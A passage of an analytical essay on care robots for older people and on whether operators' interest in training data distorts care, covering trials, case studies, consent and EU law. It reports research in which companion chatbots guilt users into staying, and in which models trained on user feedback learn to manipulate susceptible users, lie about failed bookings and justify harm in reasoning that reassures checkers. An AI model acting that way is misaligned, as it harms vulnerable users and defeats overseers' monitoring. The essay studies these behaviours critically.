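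Higher employment could partly result from the extra work Wright described. Eggleston and colleagues accept that robots can create new work, including maintenance and helping residents to use them. But they also found that homes had less trouble keeping staff, which suggests that the extra work isn't the main explanation, since more tiring work rarely makes people stay in a job.

The effects of monitors on residents are less clear. In a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 42% of workers who had used monitors said the devices reduced psychological burden, and 32% said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. A resident who sleeps badly may be glad that nobody opens her door at night. But Hundt, summarising Wright, notes that care workers often detect an approaching illness from subtle changes in how a resident behaves with them. A bed sensor that records how often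 she gets up would miss a change such as her no longer teasing the night staff.

Monitors also collect more information about residents than the other robots in these studies, since they record when people sleep, move and get up. In the 2020 survey, 77.1% of managers agreed that monitors help workers to understand and monitor residents' behaviour. If staff use this information to change how they look after someone, they are personalising care. Eggleston and colleagues did not ask whether staff did so, or whether the makers of the monitors received the data. They mention that care workers increasingly help to train AI systems, but only as one reason why the effects of newer robots would be harder to isolate.

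### Trials of Paro

Researchers have tested Paro more carefully than the other robots at Sakura. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest trial, which included 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. The researchers randomly assigned nine homes to Paro, ten to the same seal with its robotic features disabled, and nine to usual care. Three times a week for ten weeks, a research assistant gave each resident in the two seal groups a seal and left them alone with it for 15 minutes. In earlier studies someone had stayed to encourage the resident, so nobody could tell how much of the benefit came from that person's company.

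Comparing the working Paro with the disabled seal is the closest these studies come to testing what a robot's sensors and software add. Residents looked at the working Paro moderately more than at the disabled one and talked to it slightly more, but it did no better at improving mood or reducing agitation. Compared with usual care, Paro brought slightly more pleasure, and video recordings showed slightly less agitation. A staff questionnaire showed no difference in agitation, though many staff left it incomplete. The benefits had almost entirely disappeared five weeks after the sessions ended.

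Anger also rose a little in the early weeks among residents who had either seal, apparently because of a few people. They sometimes got angry because Paro interrupted what they were doing, other residents kept handling it, or the research assistant took it away. Anger at having it taken away might mean that they were enjoying it. Moyle and colleagues concluded that homes short of money could use a soft toy instead. Griffith University, where the trial was based, put the price of a Paro at around $8,500.

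Paro can learn its own name, but the trial did not separate the effect of that learning from the effect of moving when touched. The researchers did most of the learning, by filming each resident for half an hour on up to five occasions, roughly 1,000 hours in all, and measuring how long people smiled, spoke or seemed agitated. Where a resident could not give informed consent, a relative did, and the researchers also asked the resident to agree before each session with a seal. The residents had some pleasant afternoons, and the trial gave other care homes good evidence that an expensive robot might not be worth buying. This is a fairly clear example of secondary use that could help later residents, although the paper doesn't report whether any home changed its decision about buying one.

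Paro's inventor, Takanori Shibata of AIST, lent the trial five of the robots. The trial's public funder had no role in the research, and the results were not very favourable to Paro. Shibata was more closely involved in another study, *An RCT assessing the effects of varying exposure times* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. It describes a trial in Japanese group homes where Paro sat on a table in a shared area for an hour, either once or three times a week. An inventor who helps run a trial learns how people use his robot and can use that to improve it, but he also has an interest in a good result.

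*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* reports a trial with 85 participants in six homes. Carers' burden fell significantly in the homes that used Paro, a robotic seal, three times a week. Residents' symptoms also improved, but the improvement could have been due to chance, and the trial was too small to settle the matter. Every home had Paro, so the trial also can't show how either group would have done without it. The evidence of benefit in this trial is clearer for carers than for residents.

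*The use of technology by seniors with neurocognitive disorders in long-term care* summarises another small trial of Paro, with 43 residents who had dementia and chronic pain. Observers saw fewer signs of pain in the residents given Paro, who also took less as-needed medication, but staff ratings of pain did not differ between the groups. As in the Australian trial, researchers who watched closely saw a benefit that did not show in staff ratings. The effect may be too brief for busy staff to notice, or it may not matter much in a resident's day.

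Reviews that combine several trials differ on whether Paro reduces agitation. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* found an average effect of 0.32, on a scale where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, with a margin of error that just included zero. An earlier analysis, listed in *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, covered several kinds of robots and found a significant effect of 0.38. The two estimates are close and differ mainly in how certain they are. Some people probably benefit modestly.

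Better quality of life would matter more to most residents, but the evidence for it is weaker. Of seven robot studies in *Systematic review of the efficacy of pharmacological and non-pharmacological interventions*, only two found a significant improvement. In another, quality of life got significantly worse for people who had Paro.

### A robot for each family in New Hampshire

The University of New Hampshire's robot, which prompts Brian Marquis to eat and exercise, learns much more about its users than Paro does. *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) describes tests with five families, each lasting about six months and supported by a $2.8 million grant from America's National Institute on Aging. The team adapted the robot to each household. It reminded one man to go for a walk with his wife when the temperature rose above 65°F (18°C). Another household needed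 an alert for when the husband, who was recovering from a broken hip, tried to get out of bed at night, as he sometimes did.

One participant asked for a daily reminder to wear suitable shoes, then found it intrusive because he already knew what to do. Jing Wang, who studies the project's ethics, said the reminder had started to affect the man's sense of independence. It became a burden even though it was personalised and he had chosen it, but he could tell the team, who were there to listen.

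By September 2026 the home tests were over. The University of New Hampshire says participants found the robot reliable and easy to use and that it reduced stress for carers, but gives no figures. The tests involved five families and had no comparison group, so they could show that the robot works in real homes but not how much it helps. The team planned a larger randomised trial.

Families seem to have gained most. Carers told the researchers that paid help at home costs nearly $6,000 a month, and Momotaz Begum, the computer scientist who leads the robot's technical work, said in ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) that she is trying to reduce carers' burden. Her lab gained a working prototype, and the robot's maker, Hello Robot, gained publicity and a demanding test of its machine. It isn't clear from the university's announcements whether the company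 also received any data.

Begum is unusually open about secondary use. She hopes that working with more families will let the team cover enough variations to create "a database of care services" that meets most people's needs. The man with the broken hip would then have helped people he never met, much as Faden and colleagues think patients should. The team hasn't yet said what the database would contain. His contribution could be only the idea of a night-time alert, or it could include video of him getting out of bed. The team has been looking into wearable devices for families who don't want cameras, which suggests that it takes this question seriously.

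### Six hundred robots in Barcelona

Barcelona's project is much larger but has published less about its effects. With €3.8 million from the European Union, the city has placed 600 small robots in private homes and care centres for people in the early stages of cognitive decline. *Dancing robots bring support, company to Barcelona elderly* (Ferrer and Waldersee, 2026) describes a visit to Irene Veglison, who is 67 and lives with two cats. Her robot wakes her up, reminds her to take her medicine at nine and says goodnight. She danced to a French song playing on its screen, which was the first time she had danced in more than two decades.

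In an emergency, she can call a social worker through the robot, and staff can switch on its camera remotely to see what is wrong. She values this, saying, "There are lots of people behind it who are looking out for you." One user's good experience can't show how the robots affect others, especially people who lost interest or put theirs in a cupboard. The report gives no results for health, loneliness or the workload of the city's staff. The American company Misty Robotics builds the robots and the Catalan firm Grup Saltó distributes them, so both have gained a large customer.

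Marta Villanueva Cendán, a city councillor, said that in future the robots should detect risks and alert professionals, for example when someone has fallen and cannot respond. To make this reliable, a developer would normally need recordings of people moving around real homes, and the 600 robots already there would be an obvious source. Ferrer and Waldersee don't report what the robots record now or who may use those recordings. Veglison agreed to a robot that a social worker can look through in an emergency, but that doesn't mean she would agree to one that monitors her for signs of a fall or supplies examples for training other robots.

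### Where the learning went

None of these studies traced who benefited from what a robot or its operator learned about a person. Wright came closest, and mostly found that what was learned didn't lead to any benefit. The trials measured what happened when people had a robot, and the employment studies counted staff. Together, the studies provide a little evidence about whether robots help, but almost none about whether learning from one resident helps her, helps the next resident or only helps the company.

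Without field evidence, defenders and critics of secondary use have to rely on privacy policies, companies' descriptions of their plans, and laboratory results such as those for the speech software in Julia's robot.

Finding out who benefits would not be especially hard. A researcher could follow one bed monitor for a year and record which alerts led staff to change a resident's care, what data left the building, whether the maker used it to retrain the software, and whether the next version gave other residents fewer false alarms. The researcher would also need to record what each resident put up with, such as extra sensors or a monitor that stayed in place after she no longer needed it. Public bodies paid for the Australian trial, the New Hampshire tests, the Barcelona robots and Japan's subsidies, and they could have made such a record a condition of funding.

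## Does a stake in learning change how people are treated?

An operator has a stake in learning if it gains from what its assistant finds out about people, apart from any good this does them. It is uncertain how often this stake changes the care someone receives, because nobody has yet kept a record of this. Most of the available evidence concerns related incentives, such as keeping customers in a conversation or winning their approval. These can change how software treats people, but a stake in data works somewhat differently.

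### Four possible distortions

A stake in learning can lead an assistant to ask or watch too much. In the waking example, a bonus for each answer kept the assistant asking about something it already knew. An operator can get the same result without programming a bonus. A product team choosing between two versions of an assistant has a reason to prefer the one that also records at night, even if the night staff never look at the recordings. A researcher could check whether an assistant began asking more questions after its operator started training on the answers, and whether staff changed anyone's care because of the extra answers.

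**Prolonging contact.** A longer conversation gives the operator more speech to train on. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studies "dark patterns", design tricks that work against the user, and includes among them replies that steer people towards "prolonged, repeated, or unintended interaction". Total talking time is a poor test for this, because a lonely person may want to talk all afternoon. A better test would be how an assistant responds when someone tries to stop.

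**An operator that benefits from data may favor informative people over needier ones.** Suppose a remote worker who controls a robot has one free hour. Helping a man with severe dementia would be worth 8 to him, but the recording would be worth only 1 to the operator because his routine rarely varies. Helping a woman who is recovering from a fall would be worth 5 to her, and the recording would be worth 6 because her movements change every day. An operator that counted only the residents' benefit would help the man. If it also gives the data a weight *w*, he scores 8 + *w* and she scores 5 + 6*w*, so she gets the hour once *w* is above 0.6. To detect this, a researcher would need to measure need independently, then check whether people with similar needs got more help when their data were scarcer. The two interests sometimes coincide, as when people with dementia supply recordings to improve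 speech software.

**Discouraging independence.** When someone learns to make her own tea, the operator stops getting recordings of a robot helping her make it, so the operator might be slower than a good carer to reduce the help. Evidence would include prompts that continued after a person was managing alone, or people who did less for themselves after a year with an assistant than similar people without one. The comparison group matters because people with dementia lose skills anyway.

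All four behaviours can also have other causes. An anxious designer may monitor people too closely, and any company that charges a monthly fee gains from customers who depend on its service. To attribute a behaviour to a stake in data, a researcher would have to show that the behaviour changed when the stake did.

### A doll that waits at home

Hyodol, a South Korean company, makes a soft doll of the same name for older people. The company says about 14,500 of the dolls are in use in the country, according to *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (Geo News, 2026), an AFP report. Individuals own some, governments rent out others, and some are in nursing homes. *7살 손주 ‘효돌이’로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통* (구, 2026) reported in the same month that 185 local governments had about 500 between them, which is hard to reconcile with the company's figure.

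The doll looks like a young child. It sings, reminds people to eat and take their medicine, and tells them it loves them. It can converse using ChatGPT, and it also uses scripts that Kim Ji-hee, the company's head, wrote based on interviews with older people. One of the first was for users coming home: "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day." The doll then asks to come along next time. It also asks people to pat its head, hold its hand or share a snack with it, although it can't eat.

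Kim told AFP that the company uses voice recordings only internally, to train the doll's chatbot. Users also agree in advance to share some recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain with their welfare workers.

The company deliberately made the doll's character dependent on its user. Kim's reason is that many older Koreans spent their lives doing gruelling work to provide for their families, and feel "a profound sense of emptiness" when nobody seems to need them any more. This is a serious reason, and Kittay, who regards the ability to give care as a source of dignity, might have some sympathy with it, though the doll doesn't benefit when someone holds its hand.

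Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old former hairdresser who lives alone, got her doll from the local authority. She had become severely depressed after major back surgery and spent hours staring at the ceiling. Her daughter lives far away and also has health problems. Bang says she prefers the doll to people because "when I'm with Hyodol, I never get hurt". In Tuoi Tre News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026), another copy of the AFP report, Kim Young-bun, 79, calls her doll a source of comfort.

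Hyodol has a motive to keep people talking, since their recordings train its chatbot, and an opportunity, since it writes the lines of a character that asks for company. But the case does not show harm, and both women describe a benefit. Kim wrote the greeting by hand after her interviews, wanting it to be the warmest welcome in the world, so it did not come from software that had learned what keeps people talking. A company with no interest in recordings might have written the same line, because any business that sells or rents dolls does better if people grow fond of them.

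The greeting could still affect someone's life. A woman who feels that the doll has been waiting for her may cut short a visit to a friend, or she may take the doll with her and find that people stop to chat. Hyodol could test the effect by giving half its new users this greeting and the other half one that asks whether they had a nice time, then counting how often each group went out over six months. Bang's preference for the doll is also hard to interpret. She was lonely and in pain before it arrived, so it may have given her company she lacked, but it could also make giving up on people easier for her.

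Other companies have the same two interests. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes a nursing home in Shenzhen where one robot listens to residents' stories and others play chess or lead tai chi. Wang Yuanyuan, the home's vice president, says the robots have improved markedly because they trained in real settings. An analyst at the market research firm IDC says "emotional value" is becoming a competitive advantage for companion robots. If so, a robot that residents become attached to will sell better and collect more experience. Some people in the industry told Li and colleagues they worried about addiction and privacy.

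### What happens at goodbye

The best evidence on prolonging contact comes from companion apps, whose chatbots offer friendship or romance. Many of these apps earn money from subscriptions, advertisements or in-app purchases, so they gain when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first tested how six popular apps responded to a goodbye. They had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a chatbot and then say it was leaving. They collected 200 replies from each app.

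In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional pressure, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something she would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, never did this. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time.

De Freitas and colleagues see the contrast as evidence that an app's purpose affects its behaviour. That is plausible, but Flourish is only one app, and among the other five, Chai had the lowest rate even though it carried advertisements. The researchers talked to popular characters on three of the apps. Users create many of the characters on at least one of these apps, Character.ai, so some clingy replies may have come from a character's personality rather than from a company's decision to keep people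 online.

An experiment then tested whether the tactics work. 1,161 American adults chatted with a bot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six replies, after which they could leave by pressing a prominent button or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange with a slightly reworded neutral reply, imagined that they used the app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

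| Jessie's reply to a goodbye | Average seconds before leaving | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
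| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye, but enjoyment did not explain why. People told that Jessie had one more thing to say were curious, while the other tactics drew replies partly by annoying people. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had written back. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. One participant, whom Jessie had just "grabbed" by the arm, offered to come back after eight that evening. In a further experiment, the "one more thing" line worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen.

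The most effective line made people no more inclined to quit the app than the neutral goodbye did. This weakens the case for Tang's hope that the freedom to switch will keep providers attentive, since customers are unlikely to leave over something that doesn't bother them.

These results apply only partly to care assistants. An app that shows advertisements can earn money from every extra minute of use, but a company that wants training data needs speech its models can learn from, and a person's fourth polite attempt to leave probably teaches them little. Each further hour with the same person also tends to teach a model less than the one before. A company that wants data should therefore have less incentive to hold on to any one person than a company that wants attention, unless that person is new or unlike anyone the model has learned from.

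However, people in care may be easier to keep in a conversation. The participants in these experiments were in their forties on average, and they had a button to end the conversation. Dorothy, the care home resident who seemed to pick items to avoid offending her visitors, might have found it much harder to end a conversation with Jessie. Some people would welcome the extra minute and a half, so a researcher would have to ask them how they felt afterwards as well as time them.

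Hyodol's greeting resembles "I need you", but the doll says it when someone comes home, so it can't delay that day's outing. The experiments did not test whether such a line affects the next outing.

### Software that learns whom it can please

People wrote the lines in Jessie's experiment and in Hyodol's greeting. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that software can learn similar tactics through training. The researchers had a small language model that already had safety training talk to simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. They trained the model to produce more of what users liked and less of what they disliked, then repeated the process.

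In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing. The researchers designed 98% of the users to be independent and give sensible feedback. The other 2% approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. After training, the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility.

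A simplified example shows why. Suppose each approval scores 1, the 98% of users who are sensible approve only of good advice, and the 2% who are susceptible approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone good advice scores 0.98 on average, and giving everyone encouragement scores 0.02. A model can score 1 only if it tells the two groups apart. Training pushes the model towards the extra 0.02 even though the gain is tiny.

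The obvious safeguards were disappointing. The researchers mixed in ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, but the model remained nearly as harmful while scoring better on standard tests. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in another, where a chatbot had to book tickets with a faulty tool, the model trained on filtered data stopped lying that the booking had succeeded and instead tried to talk people out of travelling. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

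When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. An operator that checked a care assistant's reasoning might therefore read that the advice was good for the resident and be reassured, even if the advice was harmful.

All of the users were simulated, and the researchers deliberately gave some of them feedback that a model could exploit. Later studies have looked at real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health. It measures how readily models manipulate people and how far people's beliefs and decisions change. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), tens of millions of people now use AI companions, and researchers are now studying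 flattery and emotional exploitation. It adds that ethical concerns make realistic experiments difficult. This would be especially true of experiments on people with dementia.

Developers have continued to train models on simulated users. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) acknowledges that someone could use rewards from these simulations to make a system addictive, and says that its method aims at long-term satisfaction.

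How far the 2024 result applies to a stake in data depends on whether the assistant is trained to collect that data. If an operator only copies each day's recordings to a shared model, the assistant isn't rewarded for getting more of them, so training won't teach it to try. The product team might still be tempted to seek more recordings, but that is a problem with people's incentives. If the operator trains the assistant to collect as many answers or minutes of clear speech as possible, the result applies much more directly. The assistant could learn which residents never refuse a question and ask them most of its questions.

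An operator who looks only at averages could easily miss bad treatment of a small share of users. If an assistant with 14,500 users, the number Hyodol gives for its dolls, treated 2% of them badly, that would be 290 people, but the average rating would hardly change. Anyone checking a care assistant should look separately at how it treats the people who depend on it most.

### A helpline and its spin-off

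Crisis Text Line, an American charity, is the closest example of a stake in data itself. Its volunteers text with people in distress, some of them suicidal. The charity has to store these conversations so that one volunteer can take over from another. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), founding board member danah boyd explains that the charity also used them to train volunteers, although the people who sent the messages had not explicitly agreed. She thought it would have been unethical not to use them this way, because the lessons would help the next person in crisis.

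The charity also used past conversations to decide whom to answer first when there were too few volunteers. Its software analysed incoming messages to find the people at greatest physical risk. This put people's needs ahead of how much the charity could learn from them, though boyd admits that the signals could be biased and says she struggled with the decision for years. Crisis Text Line's *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* adds that the charity used data to learn that teenagers needed more help at night and to see when it needed more volunteers.

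Reierson (2024), a former volunteer and critic of the charity, traces the later commercial use of its data through archived web pages and public records in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*. In 2016, the charity told researchers on its website that it would allow no commercial use of the data, "Never ever ever." By 29 July 2017, it had removed that promise. A for-profit company called Loris was formed that November, and in January 2018 it received a licence to use transcripts stripped of names and other identifying details. Loris, which had the same chief executive as the charity, used them to develop customer service software.

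According to boyd, the board had refused to sell the data outright, although many groups wanted to buy them. It agreed to the plan partly because volunteers kept saying that their training was useful at work and at home, and companies could afford to pay for something similar. The charity also kept a significant share in Loris, which could have helped to fund the helpline. She voted for the plan mainly because she hoped that if more people learned to handle a crisis, fewer would need the service.

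Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022. EPIC (2022), a privacy group that had supported the charity's work on sharing data with academics, said that commercial use crossed an ethical line no matter how carefully anyone removed personal details. The charity gave in within days, as Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices* describes. Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* announced that it had stopped sharing data with Loris and had asked the company to delete what it held, and said that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020. boyd wrote that the board had been wrong to share the data and that, given what she had since learned, she would have voted against creating Loris.

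The change was in the organisation's rules. Critics did not complain that volunteers kept people texting for longer or gave more time to those with interesting problems, and the volunteers, who were unpaid, presumably had nothing to gain from Loris. The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that the charity dropped its promise in order to create Loris. Reierson adds that, according to one member of the charity's data ethics committee, nobody told the committee about the company.

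This case is about data rather than attention or approval, so it applies to care assistants more directly than the experiments do. It may even understate the risk, because the volunteers who wrote the helpline's messages were separate from the people who hoped to profit from them. The operator of a care assistant usually decides both what the assistant says and what happens to the recordings.

People can also lose out without anyone treating them differently. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* asks readers to imagine texting the helpline and getting a reply saying that their conversation will help a subsidiary build customer support tools, then asks, "Would you keep texting?" The essay argues that the data sharing harms everyone who needs such help, because they may decide not to ask for it. Neither the essay nor the charity's statement shows how many people stayed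 away. A man in a care home might similarly stop mentioning his pain because he knows that a company keeps the recording. Julia may already have lost the rest of her therapy sessions because of worries about privacy.

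## Consent, law and other limits on secondary use

Julia understood that a robot was recording her, wondered who else would get the recordings, and was able to stop. Many people who rely on a care assistant can't do all three. Operators and researchers usually ask permission for secondary use, and much of the law assumes that the person who answers understands the question and is free to say no.

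### What valid consent needs

Lawyers and doctors broadly agree that consent is valid only if a person has the relevant information, understands it, is capable of making the decision, and makes it without undue pressure. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person is capable if they can understand the information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it, and communicate a choice. The test applies to a particular decision at a particular time. A woman with dementia may be able to decide whether she wants a robot in her kitchen but not whether to let its maker train software on her speech. She may also be able to make both decisions in the morning but neither by evening.

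Operators tend to ask for consent once, on the day the device arrives. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) observes that consent in home care is rarely a one-time event, because people's cognition changes, staff rotate and relatives visit. A signature is poor evidence of what someone understands months later, and someone who has forgotten signing is unlikely to use their right to withdraw consent.

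People can feel pressure to consent even when nobody is pressing them. Someone who cannot wash without a robot's prompts has good reason to accept whatever conditions come with that help, and a care home resident may worry about seeming difficult. An operator can promise that the help will continue after a refusal, but the promise makes a difference only if the person believes and remembers it.

People also mistake data collection for treatment. In 1982, Appelbaum, Roth and Lidz described psychiatric patients in research who believed their treatment had been chosen to suit them, although researchers had explained that they assigned treatments by chance. They called this the therapeutic misconception. People could easily make the same mistake about a care assistant, because "How did you sleep?" sounds the same whether the answer will change someone's evening medicine or improve a speech recogniser.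 When a question is only for training, an operator could have the assistant say "This one is for the company that makes me", which would at least give the person a chance to refuse that use.

### Deciding in advance

One substitute is to let people decide for themselves while they can still think the decision through. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, suggest that older people should choose in advance what happens to information about them and review the choice periodically.

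Good privacy instructions for a robot are hard to write. For *Rules for Robots*, Xi and Oehlberg (2026) held five sessions with each of six older adults in Calgary and used the last two to design privacy rules for a robot. Participants mostly wrote broad, strict rules, such as "do not share what I do, where I go, or what I say". One participant, Don, wanted to start by restricting everything and then relax the restrictions slowly, as he would with a new acquaintance.

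Broad rules are easy to keep track of, but they can backfire. In a story by another participant, Karen, a woman called June collapses at home, and her robot's privacy rules stop it from telling the emergency crew which medicines she takes. The rules in the study dealt mainly with what a robot could tell relatives, friends and visitors. A rule about training a model would probably be harder to write. Someone writing instructions ten years ago could hardly have foreseen a market for recordings of household chores.

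People's wishes can also change after they lose the capacity to revise their instructions. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that a person's earlier, considered wishes should govern her treatment in dementia, even if she now seems to want something else. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied that this could sacrifice the interests of the person as she is now. They were discussing medical treatment, where the choice can be a matter of life and death. Secondary use is easier to decide because stopping it rarely harms the person. An operator could treat an earlier refusal as binding, and an earlier permission as lapsing once the person shows that she objects. The operator would lose some data that could help later patients, but nobody would have to settle whether the earlier or the present person has more authority.

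### Relatives and other proxies

If the person left no instructions, a relative or someone with power of attorney usually decides. A proxy can ask the operator questions, read the policy, and notice when the service gets worse, but is less good at knowing what the person would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies and found that proxies correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68% of the time. Families probably discuss training data even less often than treatments such as ventilators.

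Proxies may also have their own interests. A daughter is not a neutral judge of whether her mother should share a robot's recordings if the robot frees up her evenings or she gets a discount for sharing them. Jenkins and Draper presented focus groups with the case of Louis, a 75-year-old who plays poker online through his robot and whose family want to stop him. Some professional carers suspected that the family might be protecting their inheritance. Some older people were more sympathetic to the family, because children "have to pick up the pieces". Several participants thought that Louis's sons should decide rather than his daughters-in-law, even though the daughters-in-law helped to look after him. The relative whom others see as entitled to decide may therefore not be the one who knows him best.

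Three of the Calgary participants wanted someone the user already trusted, such as the holder of a power of attorney, to take over the robot's settings if the user lost capacity. One of them wanted a second person to witness important changes. This seems wise, since up to a tenth of older Canadians experience abuse, according to an estimate cited by Xi and Oehlberg.

Even an honest, well-informed proxy has trouble deciding about secondary use, because proxies normally act in the person's interests and she may gain nothing from it. Under English law, research that won't benefit a person who lacks capacity must be intended to produce knowledge about her condition or the care of people who have it. The risk to her must be negligible, and researchers must have reason to think that they couldn't do the study as well with people able to consent. They must also consult someone who cares about her.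 Recordings of how people with dementia speak could meet these conditions, unlike recordings of carpets. But the conditions apply to research, and a company could describe the same work as product improvement.

### Continuing assent

A person who can't give legal consent can still show whether she is willing, so the researchers in the Australian trial of Paro asked residents before each session. Under a Minnesota law on cameras in care homes, in force since 2020, a representative may agree to a camera for a resident who lacks the capacity to decide, but must first explain it to her and ask whether she wants it. If she objects, in words or by other visible signs, the representative may not overrule her.

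Asking for assent keeps the decision with the person who has to live with the device. It fails when she is too polite to refuse, as Dorothy may have been, or when nobody can tell whether she turned her head because of the camera or a noise in the corridor. An operator that wants the recording has a reason to blame the noise, so a carer with no stake in the data should make the judgement.

A more basic problem is that she can respond only to what she notices. She can push away a tablet, but she has no way to react to a training run in a data centre a month later. The operator can therefore infer very little from her assent to the robot about whether she accepts secondary use. An operator could allow for this by discarding the recordings from any session that she tried to end.

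### People who never signed anything

A robot in a living room also records grandchildren, friends and nurses. The German Ethics Council points out that monitoring threatens the privacy of carers as well as that of the people they look after. A professional carer in one of Jenkins and Draper's Dutch groups feared that someone could program the robot "to turn against me". Recordings can expose neglect or abuse, which is a serious reason to make them. But Jenkins and Draper warn that an older person who knows the robot is checking on her carer may lose trust in the carer.

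A home-care worker can refuse to work in front of a camera only if she can afford to lose the shift. For this reason, European data protection regulators doubt that employees can usually give their employers free consent. In about a dozen American states, including California, everyone in a private conversation generally must agree before anyone records it. The Minnesota law also requires written consent from a resident's roommate.

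Software could help by keeping only the user's voice. This would be better than recognising and removing each visitor's voice, which would first require a voiceprint of every visitor. But neither method protects people the user talks about. A woman who tells her robot about her daughter's divorce can agree to share her own words, though much of what she shares is about her daughter's life.

### What people say about robots that report on them

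Jenkins and Draper's study was part of ACCOMPANY, a European project on companion robots. The 123 participants, in 21 focus groups across Britain, France and the Netherlands, were older people aged 62 to 95, relatives and friends who provided care, and professional carers. In one scenario, Marie, who is 78 and has leg ulcers, ignores her robot's reminders to move and misleads her nurse about how much she moves.

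The older people were the most willing to let the robot report to the nurse. One said that "otherwise there is no point having the robot doing these things". Other older people called this monitoring unethical or "Big Brotherish". A professional carer suggested that Marie and the nurse look at a printout together, which would be less invasive than having the robot announce that she had ignored it three times. This seems a good compromise, because Marie would at least know what the nurse knew.

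Many participants came from panels that the project had already set up, and some had taken part in its earlier activities, so they may have been friendlier to robots than most people. They were also imagining life with a robot. Jenkins and Draper argue that much depends on the robot's role. People may expect a robot that acts as an extension of the medical team to report to a nurse, but feel betrayed if a companion robot does. An assistant that offers friendship and sends recordings to its maker could also make people feel betrayed.

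In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), Londoño, Baumann and colleagues surveyed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or assist with walking. The caregivers generally liked all four, but gave the monitoring robot slightly lower ethical ratings than the delivery and walking robots. Their objections included the loss of human contact and clinical skills, surveillance, and doubts about consent from people with mental illness. One caregiver thought a relative could simply consent for a patient with dementia.

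Both studies were mostly about what a robot might tell carers and family, and neither shows how people feel about a company training its next product on their recordings. The small German care-home study by Zhong and Schmiedel comes closer. Its participants wanted the robot to keep conversations confidential from third parties and put privacy ahead of personalisation. A relative and a bystander suggested that the robot should learn about a resident by talking to her and avoid using her biography. That might spare her an awkward moment, but it would produce more recordings. Members of the public in *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) asked who would own a wellbeing robot, who could see its data, and how users could know that it had "their best interests at heart".

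### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data extra protection. To use such data, a company needs a specific legal ground, often the person's explicit consent, which must be as easy to withdraw as to give. Consent may also be invalid if a company requires users to agree to data uses that its service doesn't need. A policy like ElliQ's, which users must accept as a whole, would be difficult to defend in Europe if it covered training on health data.

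The GDPR has exceptions, including one for scientific research with safeguards. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes that would make it easier to train AI on personal data, including some sensitive data that developers could not remove without disproportionate effort.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An assistant might break this rule by persuading a confused man to stop seeing his family. It probably wouldn't break it by asking him an unnecessary question every evening, or by silently copying his recordings, since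 copying doesn't change what he does.

Another EU law, the European Health Data Space, comes close to making the duty to contribute a legal duty. From March 2029, it is due to require many holders of health data, including makers of wellness apps, to supply data for approved purposes such as research and training AI for health care. Researchers and companies will need a permit, must work in a secure system and publish their results, and may not use the data for advertising or to set insurance terms. People can opt out without giving a reason, but a person with advanced dementia would need someone else to know about this right and use it for her.

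### American law

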